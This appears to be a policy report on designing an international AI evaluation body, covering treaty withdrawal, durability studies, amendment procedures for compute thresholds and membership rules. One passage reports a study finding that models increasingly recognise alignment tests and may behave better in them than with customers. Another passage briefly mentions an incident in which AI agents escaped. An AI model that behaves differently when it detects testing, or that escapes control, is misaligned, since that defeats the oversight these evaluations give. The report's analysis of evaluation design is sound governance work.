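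A new government cannot leave a treaty merely because its predecessor signed it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if those circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. Hungary made this argument about a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, citing the end of communism in both countries, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997.

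Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how comparable treaties end. Those he surveyed mainly regulate how a single state may leave, and none sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it has achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | Notice required | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, ending the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
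| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, though many states do not recognise its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The US left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 1 year, and no notice in the first three years | The US left in 2020 and again in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | None |

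(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its article X requires three.)

Finke recommends that a treaty capping the computing power used to train AI have a five-year term and allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He bases the four months on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to keep their lead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile for notice periods among the 86 agreements studied by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau.

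Finke's reasoning does not apply to an evaluation body. A member whose models are tested can keep developing AI as fast as before, so it does not need to be able to leave quickly. A year's notice would suit such a body better, since it would give the remaining members a full budget cycle to replace the departing member's funding.

A one-year notice period is still shorter than most governments' time in office. The Paris Agreement barred countries from giving notice for the first three years and made them wait another year to leave, which together equal a US presidential term. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump was first elected, so he could not take the US out until 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. His successor rejoined in February 2021. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired and only the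 one-year wait applied.

A member's own law may also slow its departure. The British Supreme Court held in 2017 that ministers needed an act of Parliament to start leaving the EU, and a South African court ruled the same year that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliamentary approval. US presidents have ended treaties on their own authority for decades, but since 2023 a law has barred them from leaving NATO without the Senate's approval or an act of Congress. Legislators who want an evaluation body to last could include a similar condition in the law that approves its treaty.

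None of this applies to a non-binding memorandum such as the one between Australia and Canada. Either side could abandon it immediately, despite its notice clause, without breaching international law.

### What the statistics measure

Researchers have measured how long international agreements and organisations last, but none of the main studies compares treaties with memoranda. Julian Nyarko's 2019 study seems closest. It covered more than 6,000 agreements and compared treaties approved by the US Senate with executive agreements, most of which rest on an ordinary law. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list.

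Nyarko used a proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The model estimates the risk that an agreement still in force will end in the coming year, and how much each feature of the agreement multiplies that risk. After allowing for subject, partner country, president and the balance of power in Congress, Nyarko found that Senate-approved treaties were less likely to end in any given year.

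But both kinds of agreement bind the US under international law. The study therefore measures what the Senate's approval adds, and is little evidence of whether a binding text outlasts a non-binding one. It is relevant to an American government choosing between a Senate vote and a congressional-executive agreement for joining the evaluation body.

Nyarko's result may still mislead. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long the parties wanted each agreement to last. An agreement that expires on schedule has not failed. Koremenos used a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, 76 of which included the US as a party. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable matters and to have an end date.

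Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term made a deal possible because everyone knew they would renegotiate the quotas in a few years. They did so in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. The cooperation lasted about 25 years through this series of short agreements.

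Because AI is so unpredictable, governments that would refuse a permanent commitment might accept a founding treaty that runs for seven years and ends with a conference on renewal. However, opponents would know exactly when to attack the treaty, and senior evaluators may start to leave as the expiry date approaches.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 2020 study looked at organisations instead of agreements. It followed 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them ended within their first decade. Members formally dissolved 58 and replaced 61 with a successor, while 48 faded away. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

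Most such organisations rest on a treaty, so a treaty does not guarantee a long life. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely to end than others, and those that ended often had a successor. Security organisations were the most likely to end. An evaluation body would resemble both types, because its methods are scientific but governments would join it largely for security reasons. Bodies with more members also survived longer, though this may be partly because successful organisations attract members.

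An organisation can also continue to exist but achieve nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive if it still met and its members traded at least as much with each other as their size, distance and shared languages would predict. If it met but trade fell short, she classed it as a "zombie". About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent zombies and 10 percent dead. Low trade can have causes that no secretariat controls, so the share of zombies depends a good deal on the measure. A zombie evaluation body would still hold its annual meeting but no longer receive unreleased models.

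Gray links an international body's survival to staff who can act without constant approval from its members, and to a city where good people want to live. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honour the country's prime minister. As crime rose and the economy fell behind, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. Evaluators can earn high salaries at AI companies, so a poor choice of city would hurt a shared evaluation body even more.

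*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) tracked withdrawals from 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that, on average, a withdrawal did not make an organisation more likely to end. The departure of a founding member did raise the risk, but the departure of an economically powerful state was associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members united or agreed to reforms. If the US helped to create an evaluation body, it would be both a founder and a large economy, so these averages do not show what would happen if it then left.

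A 2019 study by the same two researchers examined about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. It found that states mostly left when their interests had diverged from those of the other members, or when other members had already left. It found no link with nationalist governments, though its data stopped in 2014. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) extended the count to 488 exits since 1914 and concluded that exits are often temporary. The US, for example, has left UNESCO twice since 1984 and rejoined twice, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

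### Why lasting treaties may not prove much

Governments are more willing to go through ratification for cooperation they already intend to keep, and they use memorandums for experiments. Treaties would therefore last longer than memorandums even if legal form made no difference.

A hypothetical set of 100 joint projects illustrates how large this effect can be. In half of them, both governments value the work highly, and 80 percent of these projects are still running after ten years, whatever their legal form. In the other half, one government has doubts, and only 40 percent last that long. The governments mostly reserve treaties for the projects they value.

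| Form | Highly valued projects | Doubtful projects | Still running after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 40 | 10 | 36 of 50 (72 percent) |
| Memorandum | 10 | 40 | 24 of 50 (48 percent) |

Treaties look much more durable when only the last column is considered. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how much each government valued the project at the start, which is hardly ever on record.

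Allowing for subject matter barely changed Nyarko's results, so differences between subjects such as tax and defence do not explain them. Two agreements on the same subject could still differ in importance, and no statistical test can rule this out. Koremenos suspects that governments choose the form to suit the problem, using executive agreements where they expect to change the terms soon.

The bias may also run the other way. Governments sometimes insist on a treaty because they distrust each other, as in arms control, and such agreements are fragile from the beginning. A drafter therefore cannot use the statistics to estimate how many years a treaty would add to the life of an evaluation body. A treaty's effects on withdrawal are more modest but more certain. A member must give notice, still owes its debts after leaving, and sometimes needs a vote in parliament before it can leave.

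### One president, every legal form

In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of all the intergovernmental organisations to which the US belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). The review led to a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 that directed the government to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them within the UN system (United Nations University 2026). The list includes bodies of every legal form that the founders of an evaluation body might consider.

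| Legal basis | Examples on the list | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change; International Tropical Timber Organization | Formal notice: one year for the first, 90 days for the second |
| Political declaration | Global Counterterrorism Forum; Freedom Online Coalition | Ceasing to take part |
| Swiss association or foundation | International Union for Conservation of Nature; Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund | Resigning or ending contributions |
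| Decision of UN bodies | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change; UN Population Fund | Ceasing to take part and to pay |

A treaty evidently did not stop a president who wanted to leave an organisation, but it did delay the formal exit. Even if the US had given notice under the climate convention on the day of the memorandum, it would remain a party until January 2027. The delay may matter little in practice, because a government can stop sending delegates and money long before its membership ends. The list alone cannot show which form is safest, because that would require a comparison with all the bodies of each kind that the US stayed in.

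Treaties can also make it harder to return. A later president could rejoin the Global Counterterrorism Forum by sending someone to its next meeting. The Senate consented to the climate convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president could rejoin based on that vote or would need a new one. If two thirds of the Senate had to agree again, the US might stay out for many years, even under presidents who wanted to rejoin. The founders of an evaluation body can reduce this problem by letting a former member take part as an observer while it completes its procedures at home.

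### An agency agreement that has lasted eighty years

Non-binding cooperation can also last for decades, as it has in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. An older example is what became known as the UKUSA agreement, which the British and American signals intelligence boards signed on 5 March 1946. They undertook to exchange intercepted foreign communications and the results of their codebreaking. Neither Parliament nor the Senate voted on the agreement, and the public could not read it until 2010. Either side could end it at any time by giving notice. The arrangement, later extended to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is still in use after 19 British prime ministers and 14 US presidents, counting those in office when it was signed.

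In the 1980s, New Zealand's signals intelligence cooperation with the US, which operated without a treaty, proved more durable than their defence treaty. New Zealand began to refuse visits by nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships, and in February 1985 it turned away an American destroyer. The US suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under the 1951 ANZUS treaty, which the Senate had approved. It also supplied less intelligence, but the agencies continued to cooperate on signals intelligence, and New Zealand opened a new interception station in 1989.

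The agencies had strong reasons to keep cooperating. Each country intercepts signals that the others cannot reach from their own territory, and staff have worked in each other's offices for generations. A government that left would immediately lose valuable intelligence. The agreement was also secret for decades, so no candidate could campaign against it. An evaluation body that publishes reports and warns about commercial products would not have this protection.

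AI testing is also more one-sided at present. Britain needs American models, while the US can test those models at home and would lose mainly British expertise if the cooperation ended. Washington would therefore lose little by interrupting access and later restoring it. Other members could give Washington more to lose by building something the American center lacks, such as tests in dozens of languages or a large replica of a national power grid for cyber trials. They would have to keep the test materials under the body's control rather than in a single institute, or an election in one of their own countries could interrupt the testing too.

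## How to keep the body's rules current as AI capabilities change

An evaluation body that outlasts several governments is of little use if it still tests only for the dangers known when it was founded. The founders can fix its purpose and voting rules for decades, but they should expect to change the definition of a covered system, the list of dangerous abilities, the test methods and the security requirements much sooner.

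### Which rules age fastest

Test methods may stay useful for only months. In a November 2026 study announced in METR's *Notes*, researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than with customers, so a treaty should not name particular tests.

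Security requirements change after incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The list of dangerous abilities changes more slowly, but governments still do not fully agree on it. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the EU's code of practice for the most capable models lists harmful manipulation. The Paris signatories did not single it out.

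The past may also be a poor guide to how often the rules will need revision. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures.

### A mandate for models above 10²⁶ operations

A covered system is usually defined by a numerical threshold, but the set of models above a fixed threshold can change as AI develops. Suppose the founding treaty says the body "shall evaluate every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations." Drafters would have good reason to choose this figure, since California, New York and Illinois all use it. It comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, according to Maldonado.

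The figure fails because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the factor is *r*, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ operations after *t* years.

| Time since the treaty fixed the figure | Operations needed if *r* = 3 | Operations needed if *r* = 60 |
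|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 6 months | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |

The lower rate is safer for planning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the required computing halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of roughly three or four a year. The sixtyfold figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and depends on the weights its author chose for different capability levels. MIRI, where Barnett also works, wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

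Even at the lower rate, the mandate would be out of date on its first day. If governments take between 21 months and five years to negotiate and ratify the treaty, a developer could by then match the original 10²⁶ model with between a seventh and a 240th of the computing. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the body would have no mandate to test it.

Developers can also stay below the threshold without any such progress, by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (*distillation*) or by letting a model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. None of the existing thresholds it examined counts the computing a model uses to answer.

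The same threshold can also cover too many models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A laboratory with staff for a dozen thorough evaluations a year could not keep up.

Whether the members should lower or raise the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. The threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient if they want to catch every model that can help with a biological attack, but it will probably have to rise if they want to examine only the leading models of the day. Proposals for AI treaties do not agree on a number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would make training above a set limit illegal, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

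The treaty could instead define covered systems by what they can do, as the EU's AI Act partly does when it refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models. But a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. Under California's law, officials who review its definition are to consider whether developers can tell in advance if it applies to them and whether outsiders can check, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A computing threshold does well on the first point. The treaty could therefore describe the systems in general words and put the threshold in a *technical annex*, which members can change by a simpler procedure than the main text.

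### The ordinary amendment

Without such a procedure, members would have to amend the treaty by adopting new text and then ratifying it. Under the IAEA's Statute, two thirds of the members voting at the General Conference must approve an amendment, and two thirds of all members must then accept it under their own constitutions. The conference approved two amendments on 1 October 1999. According to the IAEA's *Statute amendments*, one changes the composition of the Board of Governors and the other replaces the annual budget with a two-year one.

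Neither is known to have entered into force. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances of the change to the Board by June 2025, when 120 were needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70. Governments lost interest early, as 41 of the 70 had accepted by the end of 2004. The US, Russia and China still have not. The number needed also rises as the agency gains members, because two thirds of them must accept.

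A government can delay an amendment in this way just by failing to act on it, even if it doesn't oppose it. An evaluation body with ten members would collect acceptances more easily than the IAEA with 180, but four inactive parliaments could still keep the threshold at 10²⁶.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had trouble amending its 1960 safety convention. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974 they wrote a new convention, known as SOLAS, that included all six sets and a different procedure for later amendments. Under this procedure, called *tacit acceptance*, an amendment binds every party that does not object by a set date.

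The procedure appears in article VIII, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces:

1. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts the proposal by two thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. The parties then have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee so decides.
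4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for everyone except the objectors.

A party that needs more time can also exempt itself from an amendment for a year. If a party objects to an amendment, other parties may refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on matters the amendment covers. Members of an evaluation body could likewise refuse to rely on tests that an objector runs by outdated methods.

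Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. But the procedure covers only the technical parts of SOLAS, and two thirds of the parties must still expressly accept a change to the articles. The IMO's founding treaty is as slow to change as the IAEA's Statute. An amendment adopted in November 1993 entered into force in November 2002, and i-law lists another from December 2021 as still not in force.

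Copying the tonnage rule would be risky, because if members whose companies build half of the world's frontier models could block a change, the US could do so alone.

Tacit acceptance also cannot resolve disagreements among members. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships pay for emissions above a limit. They planned to adopt it that October as an amendment to MARPOL, the IMO's pollution convention, using tacit acceptance. BIMCO, a shipping association, reports in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that some members proposed using explicit acceptance instead, which MARPOL also allows, and that this would have left the start date uncertain.

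The IMO members never voted on the procedure. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) reports that they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. On 4 December 2026, cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) reported that they had again failed to agree and would continue in 2027. An evaluation treaty should specify which procedure applies to each annex, so that opponents of a change cannot reopen that question. It should also keep fees and new duties for companies out of the annexes.

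### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer can be changed faster, and its parties have less room to opt out of changes. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties make "adjustments" to the limits on gases that the protocol already controls. They must receive a proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Six months after the UN notifies the parties, the adjustment binds all of them, even those that voted against it.

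The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991. Adjustments of 7 December 1995 took effect for most of the gases concerned on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Both waits were about eight months. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

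The parties cannot use this procedure to control a new gas. Adding hydrofluorocarbons in October 2016 required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An evaluation body could similarly let members adjust the 10²⁶ figure by vote but require ratification before it could examine a new kind of risk. A double majority might also reassure countries with frontier developers. In a small body, though, it could go too far by giving individual countries a veto. If only two of ten members had such developers, a majority of the two would mean both.

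### The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that states must declare and open to inspection. Under Article XV, a government sends a proposed change to the director-general, who evaluates it within 60 days. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the change is approved if no party objects within another 90 days. If a party objects, the change goes to the annual conference of all parties. Changes take effect 180 days after the director-general announces their approval.

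The parties first changed the schedules after the March 2018 attempt to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Novichoks were not on the schedules. According to Costanzi and Koblentz's *Updating the CWC* (2020), Canada, the Netherlands and the US proposed adding two families of them on 25 October 2018, and the Council recommended this by consensus in January 2019. The Council did not recommend Russia's rival proposal, and in April Russia objected to the three countries' proposal.

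The two sides negotiated over the summer, and Russia dropped the most disputed part of its list. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. Notification followed on 10 December, and the changes entered into force on 7 June 2020 (OPCW 2020). The whole process took a little over 19 months, about seven of them because of one objection.

The delay did less harm than it might have, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. Only the duties to declare Novichoks and admit inspectors had to wait. To limit the harm from similar delays, an evaluation treaty should let the body examine any model that its members have good grounds to think dangerous, and should use the 10²⁶ figure only to decide which models the body must test even without such grounds.

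Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that those governments kept the agents off the original schedules partly to avoid publicising a new class of weapon. A public list of dangerous AI abilities raises the same problem if it is too detailed. The annex could name broad fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while the body keeps the exact tasks in a confidential test plan.

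Article XV also excludes parts of the convention's confidentiality annex from the quick procedure. The founders of an evaluation body should protect their rules on access to model secrets in the same way, because developers will have relied on those rules when they handed over their models.

### Framework treaties and protocols

A *framework treaty* sets out general aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later treaties called protocols. In March 1985, states agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer, and they added the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later. The method suits governments that want to start before they agree on everything.

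A framework does little to keep the 10²⁶ figure current, however, because each protocol needs separate ratification and binds only the states that ratify it. Members could end up testing different models under different protocols. A framework would work better for adding whole tasks, such as inspecting developers' security.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider a framework convention perhaps the most workable form for governing AI internationally. They warn that many earlier framework conventions have been ineffective, and recommend including firm duties from the start on matters where states already agree. For an evaluation body, those matters would be the laboratory, its budget and its confidentiality rules. Without such duties, the convention would take years to ratify and differ little from a political charter.

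### Letting a council or director decide

Members can change a rule fastest if they give the power to a smaller group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². Both figures could change after the agreement takes effect. An executive council, at first just the US and China, would govern the agreement, because changes are easier when fewer parties have to consent. In an evaluation body with ten members, however, eight are unlikely to let the other two decide what it tests. A council on which all ten vote could still change the rules much faster than ten parliaments.

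Legislators in the EU and California have made different choices about such powers. The European Commission can amend the computing threshold in the AI Act by a *delegated act*, a regulation made under powers the Act grants. California's Senate Bill 53 originally let the attorney general redefine which developers it covers, but legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the 10²⁶ computing threshold stays until the legislature changes it.

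### Review and expiry clauses

California's yearly report requirement is a review clause. Such a clause ensures that somebody looks at the rule, but the old figure stays in force if nobody acts on the advice. An expiry clause puts more pressure on the members because the rule lapses unless they renew it. But it also lets anyone who can block renewal abolish the rule, which is dangerous when the rule is the body's mandate.

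It would be safer to write yearly reductions in the threshold into the annex. The threshold could fall by two thirds each year, roughly matching the threefold annual improvement in training efficiency, unless the council votes to keep it. The council could do so if efficiency improved more slowly than expected or too many models qualified.

The table shows who could block a lower threshold under each technique if the 10²⁶ mandate were redrafted for a body with ten members, assuming that all ten vote.

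| Technique | Clause on the threshold | Who could block a lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | "A change takes effect when seven members have ratified it." | Four members that do nothing |
| Tacit acceptance | "A change adopted by two thirds takes effect after one year unless four members object." | Four members that vote against it or object in time; one can exempt only itself |
| Adjustment | "Members may change the figure by two thirds. The change binds all members after six months." | Four members that vote against it |
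| Objection procedure | "A change recommended by the council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. The conference then decides by two thirds." | One member can delay it; four can defeat it at the conference |
| Protocol | "Members shall set the figure in a protocol, which binds those that ratify it." | Each member, but only for itself |
| Delegated power | "The director may set the figure between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. The council may annul the change by majority within 60 days." | The director, by not proposing it, or six members |
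| Automatic reduction | "The figure falls by two thirds each year unless the council decides otherwise by majority." | Six members |

An adjustment clause or a delegated power within fixed limits seems best for the threshold. Tacit acceptance would suit security requirements, because a member may need time to rebuild its test facilities. Test methods should not be in the treaty; the director can set them and tell the members afterwards.

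### The objection that parliaments lose control

Each quick procedure allows a rule to change without a new vote in every parliament. A legislature might therefore approve a treaty that covers a handful of models from the largest companies and find five years later that it covers hundreds, including some from small domestic firms. California's legislators evidently saw this danger in their own attorney general, even though they could overrule that official far more easily than they could overrule an international council.

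National courts have set some limits. In 2001 Germany's Constitutional Court held that NATO's new strategic concept did not need a fresh vote in the Bundestag, because it stayed within the programme parliament had approved with the treaty. An American appeals court was more cautious in Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA (2006). Parties to the Montreal Protocol had decided how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, countries could still produce for critical uses, and an environmental group argued that the US government had allowed too much. The court held that the parties' decisions were not law that American judges could enforce, reasoning that to treat them as law would raise doubts about giving legislative power to an international body.

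Drafters can answer much of the objection in the treaty itself. If parliaments approve a range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, they have already accepted every figure within it. An objection period gives them time to tell their government to oppose a change, provided the body publishes the proposal with an estimate of how many models and companies it would affect. The EU's AI Act has similar safeguards. The European Parliament or the Council can reject a delegated act within three months, extendable by another three, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

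Parliaments also keep control over companies, because a new threshold in the annex applies to developers only through national law. That law can refer to the annex as it stands at any time, or to a fixed version that officials must update. Australia updated its chemical weapons regulations after the 2019 decision. ASNO, the responsible office, first checked with industry that nobody in the country was using the chemicals. ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* records that the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, the same day as the international ones.

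These safeguards are enough for a number or a security standard, but not for a power to suspend sales or raise members' contributions. Parliaments should approve such a power by ordinary amendment, even if it takes years.

### What a memorandum gains and loses

Agencies working under a memorandum don't need these procedures. If the ten institutes had written 10²⁶ into their memorandum, they could change it to 10²⁵ as soon as all ten agreed, perhaps within weeks. The Network changed its name and focus at a single meeting, and the Financial Action Task Force issued new rules on terrorist financing within two months of the September 2001 attacks.

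The institutes could weaken their rules just as quickly. Suppose a developer complains that testing delays its releases, and its government presses the other governments to raise the threshold to 10²⁷. They could agree by exchanging letters, and parliaments and the public might not hear of it until the next model went untested. Under an adjustment clause, the same government would have to circulate its proposal six months in advance and win seven votes.

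A treaty can also make rules easier to tighten than to relax. For example, a simple majority could lower the threshold, while raising it would take eight votes and published reasons. Members could still raise it if 200 models qualified and the laboratory could not test them all. The institutes could copy this rule into a memorandum, but it would protect the threshold only as long as all of them chose to follow it.

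## How to admit new members and handle departures

Under a two-thirds rule, four of ten members can block a change to the testing rules. If five more countries join, it takes six members to block a change. New members also gain access to the test results, so the founders have to decide early who may join later and on what terms.

### Joining a treaty

*Accession* means joining a treaty that others have already concluded. Any state can accede to the Chemical Weapons Convention by depositing a document, without the existing parties' approval. Open accession suits a ban, which works better the more countries accept it. It would be reckless for an evaluation body that holds unreleased models, because the members could not turn away a government they expected to leak.

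Treaty laboratories let existing members decide who joins. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the charter of the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, requires a unanimous decision to admit a state that did not take part in creating the organization. ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) has the same rule for the forecasting centre in Reading, England, and its council also sets the conditions for each new member.

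CERN has grown from 12 members to 25 under this rule. Slovenia, the latest to join, spent eight years as an associate before its official gazette published the convention (Uradni list, 2025). But CERN publishes its results, so its members have little reason to keep anyone out. In an evaluation body, unanimity could let one government exclude a candidate permanently.

The World Trade Organization's founding agreement offers a compromise. Two thirds of the members can approve an accession, and a member that objects can refuse to apply the trade rules between itself and the newcomer. An evaluation treaty could also admit members by a two-thirds vote and let an outvoted member withhold its secrets from the new one.

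The accession clause is worth getting right at the start, because amending it later can take years. ECMWF's council adopted a new accession clause in April 2005, along with other changes meant to widen the membership. Every member had to accept the package, and the UK government's *Amendments to the Convention establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2006) still listed it as not in force fourteen months later. It took effect in June 2010.

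### Joining a memorandum

A new agency joins a common memorandum by signing it, usually once the others agree. If the agencies have only bilateral memoranda, the newcomer needs one with each of them. Linking *n* agencies this way takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 memoranda, one for each pair. For ten agencies, that is the 45 memoranda mentioned earlier, compared with ten signatures on one common text.

| Event | Bilateral memoranda | One common memorandum |
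|---|---|---|
| Ten agencies start | 45 texts, 90 signatures | 1 text, 10 signatures |
| An eleventh joins | 10 new texts | 1 new signature |
| All agree to change a clause | 45 amendments | 1 amendment |
| One of the ten closes | 9 texts lose a partner | The other nine continue |

The five bilateral arrangements described earlier, plus a British partnership with France mentioned in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), cover only six of the 45 pairs among the Network's ten members. Bilateral texts do have the advantage of letting each pair decide how much to trust each other. Agencies can keep this advantage by signing a common text on methods and joint tests, and adding bilateral texts for secrets.

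A common memorandum can still be selective about who joins. Securities regulators have used one since 2002 to exchange evidence about fraud and market manipulation, and more than 120 have signed. It is not legally binding, but applicants must show before signing that their national law lets them obtain and share the evidence. Evaluation institutes could similarly check whether an applicant can protect a confidential report from disclosure.

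### Parties that fit badly

The CERN and ECMWF conventions admit only "States", so the EU could not join a body that copied their wording. To include the European AI Office, the only evaluation body that can act on its own findings, a treaty has to let regional organisations join.

The Office then sits beside EU member states. In the Network, the EU and France are both members, while Germany and Italy took part at the launch only through the EU (Adan, Guest and Araujo, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). This overlap matters little in a forum that rarely votes. In a treaty body with one vote per member, France, Germany and the EU would have three votes on a matter that EU law may already have settled for all of them. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which the EU joined in 1991, avoids this overlap by letting either the EU or its member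 states vote on a given matter, but not both. When the EU votes, it casts one vote for each member state entitled to vote.

The Office is also a regulator that can fine companies, so a company may not want it to see the results of voluntary tests. The founders could bar members from using those results as evidence in enforcement, though the Office could hardly ignore a serious danger that the tests revealed.

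A country without an institute poses an easier problem. The World Meteorological Organization requires its member states to have a weather service, but a similar rule could have excluded France, Kenya and Australia from the Network. Judging by CSIS's account, they had not announced institutes of their own when they became founding members. Nor does every country need its own institute. Adan and colleagues say that setting one up in each country could be wasteful, and mention regional institutes as an alternative. A treaty can instead have each member name an authority, which could be a ministry, a university or an institute it shares with its neighbours.

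Agencies also change after they sign. In May 2026, the US renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations, and widened its scope. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

Under a treaty, the state remains a member even if it reorganizes or closes its agencies. A memorandum's members are the agencies themselves, so it needs a clause that transfers an agency's membership to any office that takes over its evaluation work. If no office does, the membership should lapse. Otherwise, the other agencies may send confidential reports to a ministry that no longer employs any evaluators.

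### Votes and budget shares

CERN and ECMWF both give each member one vote and set contributions every three years by national income. A member loses its vote if its arrears exceed its dues for the current and previous year, unless the council makes an exception.

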